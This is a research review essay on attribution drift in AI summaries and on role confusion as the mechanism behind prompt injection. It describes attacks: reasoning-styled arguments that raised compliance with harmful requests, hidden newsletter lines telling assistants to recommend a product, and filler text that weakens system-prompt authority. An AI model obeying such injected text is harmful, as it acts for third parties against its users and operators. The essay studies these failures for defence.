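Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) introduced the term "attribution drift" in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* for dropping the "X says" from a reported claim. They tested three AI tools on the kind of document search that reporters do, using 300 news articles, court papers and academic studies about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, with 10, 100 or 300 of the documents available.

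Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one error. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they described a document's purpose or audience without any basis in its text, or failed to correctly identify who had made a claim. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok. Some answers used the phrase "is seen as" without identifying who held the view.

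The sample is small, and one person judged all of it. The counts per tool are also inconsistent. In the method section, ChatGPT gave 10 answers and Gemini 15, but the results reverse these numbers. Both tools have a 40% error rate either way. The method section is probably right, because its counts imply 36 errors in total, which fits the statement that the five worst were 14% of all errors. NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers, made errors in only 2 of 15 answers. That is encouraging, but if all three tools were equally unreliable, NotebookLM would still do this well by luck about 7% of the time.

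A much larger study found the same kind of error in ordinary news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters assess 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, most often with sourcing (31% of answers). Failure to separate opinion from fact was a significant problem in 6%, though this ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, perhaps in part because some journalists were stricter than others.

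When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim it took from an interview with a politician. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as undisputed, though several economists had challenged it. In both cases, Copilot repeated a named speaker's slant as its own assertion, in a neutral tone.

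The assistants added opinions about as often as they lost track of them. Of the 2,221 answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's work, 141 (also 6%) contained a significant value judgement that was not in the source. ChatGPT called Trump's methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a researcher's view about climate change and forest fires. Crediting a person's view to a news organisation could affect the next model that reads the answer, because the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment generally gave more weight to newspapers than to individuals.

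In one case, a model copied both the voice and the claim of its source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a comedy segment. The humour should have been a sign that the speaker was not reporting news, but Gemini repeated both the accusation and a lewd joke, and cited Radio France as the source.

These assistants date from mid-2025 and had already improved. Among answers the BBC assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in the second. Evidence on newer systems is thinner. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can still get facts right while failing on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. The broadcasters were still citing their 2025 figures in July 2026, according to *EBU calls for AI governance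 frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026). The best evidence on recent models is probably Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which one-sided documents produced one-sided answers.

### Does copied wording predict a copied slant?

If models took on a source's slant mainly by adopting its voice, the summaries that borrow the most wording from the source should also be the most slanted. None of the experiments above measured both borrowed wording and slant in the same summaries, but several provide relevant evidence, most of it against this prediction.

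The plain-language summaries are the best evidence. They replaced the abstracts' technical style with language for children, and the effect of spin on the three readers was as large as before. The effect also depended very little on which of the 22 models wrote the summary. The models presumably differed in how closely they followed the original phrasing, so if copying mattered much, some models' summaries should have carried noticeably more spin than others'. However, all the models were writing for a fifth grader and may all have copied very little, which weakens this argument.

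The tablet review is a small example of the opposite, since its summary kept the customer's voice but shifted the balance of praise and complaint. Copying the medical abstracts closely would have preserved the limits that the models dropped. But copying does carry a slant when the summary repeats a speaker's words without attribution, as Copilot did with the NATO interview. Putting the same words in quotation marks and naming the politician would have made the summary a fair report. Both versions would score nearly the same on a count of phrases shared with the interview.

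A proper test would have one model summarise each of Boutron's 60 abstracts twice, once keeping the original phrasing wherever possible and once entirely in its own words. Other readers, preferably including people, would then rate the treatments from the summaries. If the gap in ratings between spun and neutral sources was 3.4 points for the close summaries and 2 for the reworded ones, wording would account for a good part of the slant. Given the evidence so far, a drop that large would be surprising.

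Rewriting sources in flat language first may therefore not fully protect a model from their slant. A rewrite can remove words like "gentle" and "remarkable" without changing which facts are included. For example, rewording the published breast cancer abstract would not restore the death rates, which it omits.

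## Does a model keep track of whose words it is reading?

A model can report that "the company says Noctavine improves sleep" only if it can identify which words in its context are the company's. Models have labels to help with this, but a passage's style can influence the model more than its label does. This can cause attribution drift, or lead a model to act on a stranger's words as if they came from its user or from itself.

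### What role tags do

A model receives its context as a single stream of text. The software around it adds hidden role tags to show whether each passage comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, a tool such as a web search, or the model itself. Many recent models also have a tag for their private reasoning, which they write before answering. Each role carries a different degree of authority. For instance, the model should generally do what its user asks, but should treat a web page only as a source of information.

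The Noctavine newsletter arrives inside tool tags if an agent finds it on the web, but if a user pastes it into a chat, it becomes part of the user's turn, with no tag separating the company's sentences from the user's question. The model then has to rely on quotation marks, layout and changes in voice. Some sensitivity to voice helps here, because a jump from "can you summarise this?" to "Our community is sleeping deeper than ever!" is a good sign that someone else has started speaking.

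Much of the research on this problem concerns indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page as if its user had given them. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model mistook the source of the instructions or identified it correctly and followed them anyway.

### Reading the speaker from a model's activity

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied whether models keep track of whose words they are reading. They used role probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. A probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognize the writing style and ignore the tags, because text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each role's tags.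 The words were identical in every version, and filler text kept the passages at matching positions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

For each token, the probe calculates

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where *h* is the model's activity at that token, *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are numbers fitted for role *r*, and the sum runs over all the roles. As an invented example with five roles, suppose a token scores 2 for user, 0.5 for tool and 0 for each of the other three. The exponentials are about 7.4, 1.6 and 1 each, so the probability is 61% for user and 14% for tool.

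The researchers then applied a probe to a chat about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had written the assistant's side. The probe had learned only from tags, but it responded to the style of the text. It gave the model's private reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags in place, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole chat inside user tags. In that last case, the same passages scored only 2% as user text.

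They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, keeping the users' messages and having each model write its own replies. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role.

| Probability of the original role (%) | User messages, correct tags | User messages, tool tags | Model's replies, correct tags | Model's replies, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
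| **gpt-oss-20b** | 99.7 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 85.1 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 88.2 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| **Nemotron-3-Nano** | 88.1 | 78.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | 83.6 | 75.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

The figures under tool tags are not close to zero, so the tags alone don't determine whose words a model takes the text to be. Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent text by its style, and that a tag and a style that matches it produce much the same internal signal.

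The tags do have some effect, since every figure falls when the tag is wrong. The probe may also understate that effect, because its probabilities must add up to 100%. If a user-like style raised the user score in the invented example from 2 to 4, the probability of tool would drop from 14% to 3% without any change in the tool score. A model could therefore represent both that a passage sounds like a user and that a tool supplied it, and the probe would mainly show whichever was stronger.

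Later work has found the probes useful but far from perfect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to detect prompt injections in newer Qwen and Gemma models. In a test the paper calls exploratory, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

### The same argument in another style

Ye and colleagues tested whether style changes what a model does, which a probe reading doesn't show, by comparing two versions of the same text. Six OpenAI models complied with harmful requests about 61% of the time when the user's message included an argument written in the style of a model's private reasoning, and about 10% of the time when the same argument was in ordinary prose.

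Most of the experiments on authoritative documents changed the claims along with the style, so either could explain their results. Here a second model rewrote each passage, with instructions to keep the content and remove only the features typical of model reasoning. Rewriting can weaken a point or lose a detail, so the content stayed only nearly the same. But the quality of the argument hardly seems to have mattered. Passages with absurd reasons worked about as well as passages with plausible ones (60% against 63%), so a slightly weaker argument is unlikely to explain a drop of 51 percentage points. This is strong evidence that style can make a text more influential.

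In gpt-oss-20b, the passages registered on the probe as the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 79% in the original style and 29% after the rewrite. Changing only the sentence structure lowered the figure to 42%, while changing only the pronouns lowered it to 75%. Deleting "we" and "our" from a document might therefore leave most of its voice in place, though that depends on the voice.

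Across both versions, models complied with 9% of the passages that registered least strongly as reasoning and 90% of those that registered most strongly. Much of that range comes from combining the two versions, which already differed in both compliance and how strongly their passages registered as reasoning, so the relationship is less informative than it looks.

The experiment also tested an unusual voice, because a model has good reason to rely on its own reasoning, which has a distinctive style. The result doesn't show that a sermon or a newsletter would gain influence in the same way.

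### Could a cheerful web page change the model's character?

Ye and colleagues speculate that a document's tone could carry over into a model's sense of its own persona, but they did not test this. In their example, an agent reads an enthusiastic product page that contains no instructions. The agent's persona becomes more enthusiastic, which makes it more inclined to recommend the product. A seller could try thousands of versions of the page and keep the one that most often won a recommendation. This is very close to the idea that a document's voice causes a model to adopt the document's beliefs.

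Their measurements also point to a risk in rewriting sources. Text that sounds like a chatbot is the most likely to be mistaken for the model's own, and the newsletter doesn't sound like one. Even inside tool tags, the models' own replies registered as the assistant's words with a probability of 85 to 98%. If a developer tries to protect an agent by having the same model rewrite every source in flat prose, the rewritten newsletter may register as something the agent itself concluded.

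That could matter, because several experiments described earlier found that models give extra weight to words presented as their own, and the chakra script reversed a truth probe's readings when it appeared in Gemma's own turns. In those cases the context attributed the words to the model, whereas here only the style would. A researcher could easily test this with an open model by supplying the newsletter as a tool result in its original voice, the model's voice, and a human editor's flat voice, with the same claims in each. The role probe would show whether the version in the model's voice registered as the model's own words, and a follow-up question would show whether the model was also more likely to accept its claims.

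### Position and type of task

Models can also use cues other than style as a proxy for the source of a text. In *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's text was ambiguous. In one example, the task was to label a question as being about a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

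The training made the model much better at resisting user text that tried to override the system's task. But swapping the contents of the system and user roles left the replies largely unchanged. The model had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions whichever role they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training reduced this problem.

The researchers then found that the model used a second shortcut, giving special authority to whatever came first. A few harmless general sentences placed before the system's real task could make the model follow the user's text instead. In one test, this cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Putting meaningless empty tokens before the task also weakened its authority. Ye and colleagues found a related pattern in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the very start of the context registered almost entirely as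 system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens later scored only 5% on the same measure.

Training a model to resist attacks can make it less sensitive to the source of an instruction. Wang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore its restrictions, then gave it a request. The instruction should carry more weight when it comes from the system than from the user. The ordinary model refused the request 100% of the time when the instruction came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system. After security training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. The trained model seems to have learned to recognise suspicious instructions regardless of their source.

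These models are old and the fine-tuning was narrow, so current systems may use other cues. Wang and colleagues argue that patching shortcuts one at a time will only lead to new ones. They had more success when they changed the numbers that encode each token's position, leaving a gap between the system's text and the user's so that the boundary was easier to detect.

### Obeying a text without believing it

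These experiments measured compliance, or which role a passage resembled. None asked a model whether it believed the text, which is a separate question. Suppose the newsletter contains a hidden line telling assistants to recommend Noctavine. A model that fails to keep track of authority might obey the line and still answer, when asked directly, that a survey of 40 customers proves very little. A credulous model might correctly recognize the newsletter as a company's web page and ignore the hidden line, but still find the survey convincing.

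Mistaking a text for one's own reasoning comes closer to believing it, because reasoning supplies the premises for what follows. A model that acts on an absurd reason has accepted it at least as a premise. But Ye and colleagues did not ask the models afterwards whether the reason was true. A premise that affects only one reply would be a shallow belief at most, by the standard of belief depth described earlier.

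A model can also lose track of a speaker without becoming more gullible. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing the belief.

With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often when the statement was false than when it was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false. The models often answered whether the statement was true instead of the question they were asked. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, its accuracy on false statements was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% when it didn't.

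*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an earlier version of the study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that telling nine models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false statements from 51% to 88%. The models could evidently track the user's belief, but they tended to assess whether the claim was true instead, which is nearly the opposite of adopting a speaker's beliefs. When the user said "I am 80% confident", the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time on false statements, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed 100% confidence.

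A newsletter expresses a third party's belief, which newer models handle better. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues that Nguyen and Salim extended, false beliefs in statements like "Mary believes that…" reduced accuracy by 15.5% in older models and by only 1.6% in models released from GPT-4o onwards (Nature Asia, 2025). Models can therefore use attribution when it is explicit and the question is about it.

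A summary is harder because nobody asks whose belief each sentence expresses. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, offer a possible reason why the question matters. They studied small models that had read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The evidence suggested that the models stored "blue" without a label marking it as Anna's belief, and selected between belief and reality when they reached the question. If larger models do the same with long documents, "What does the company claim about sleep?" would help them keep track of the source, while "What helps with sleep?" would not. This extrapolates from sentences about cups, but it would be easy to test.

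### What developers tell their models to do

Under the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, instructions found in documents have no authority. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, told models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, according to the passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Each instruction has an authority level, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as part of a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts.

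The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version, although the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the update also adds a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

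In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues similarly tell Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not simply carry them out. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not performative ones.

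The rule on performance works only if the model recognises where the performance ends. Role tags don't help with this. For example, the tag on the ghostwritten Noctavine post records that the model wrote the words but not that it wrote them for someone else.

Rules about authority also do little to determine which claims a model believes. An ordinary newsletter gives no orders, so a model can obey the chain of command perfectly and still believe every word. Models need separate guidance on truth, and OpenAI has added some. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For Noctavine, the unsupported premise is that 31 satisfied customers show that the powder works, and a model could accept it while keeping perfect track of who said it.
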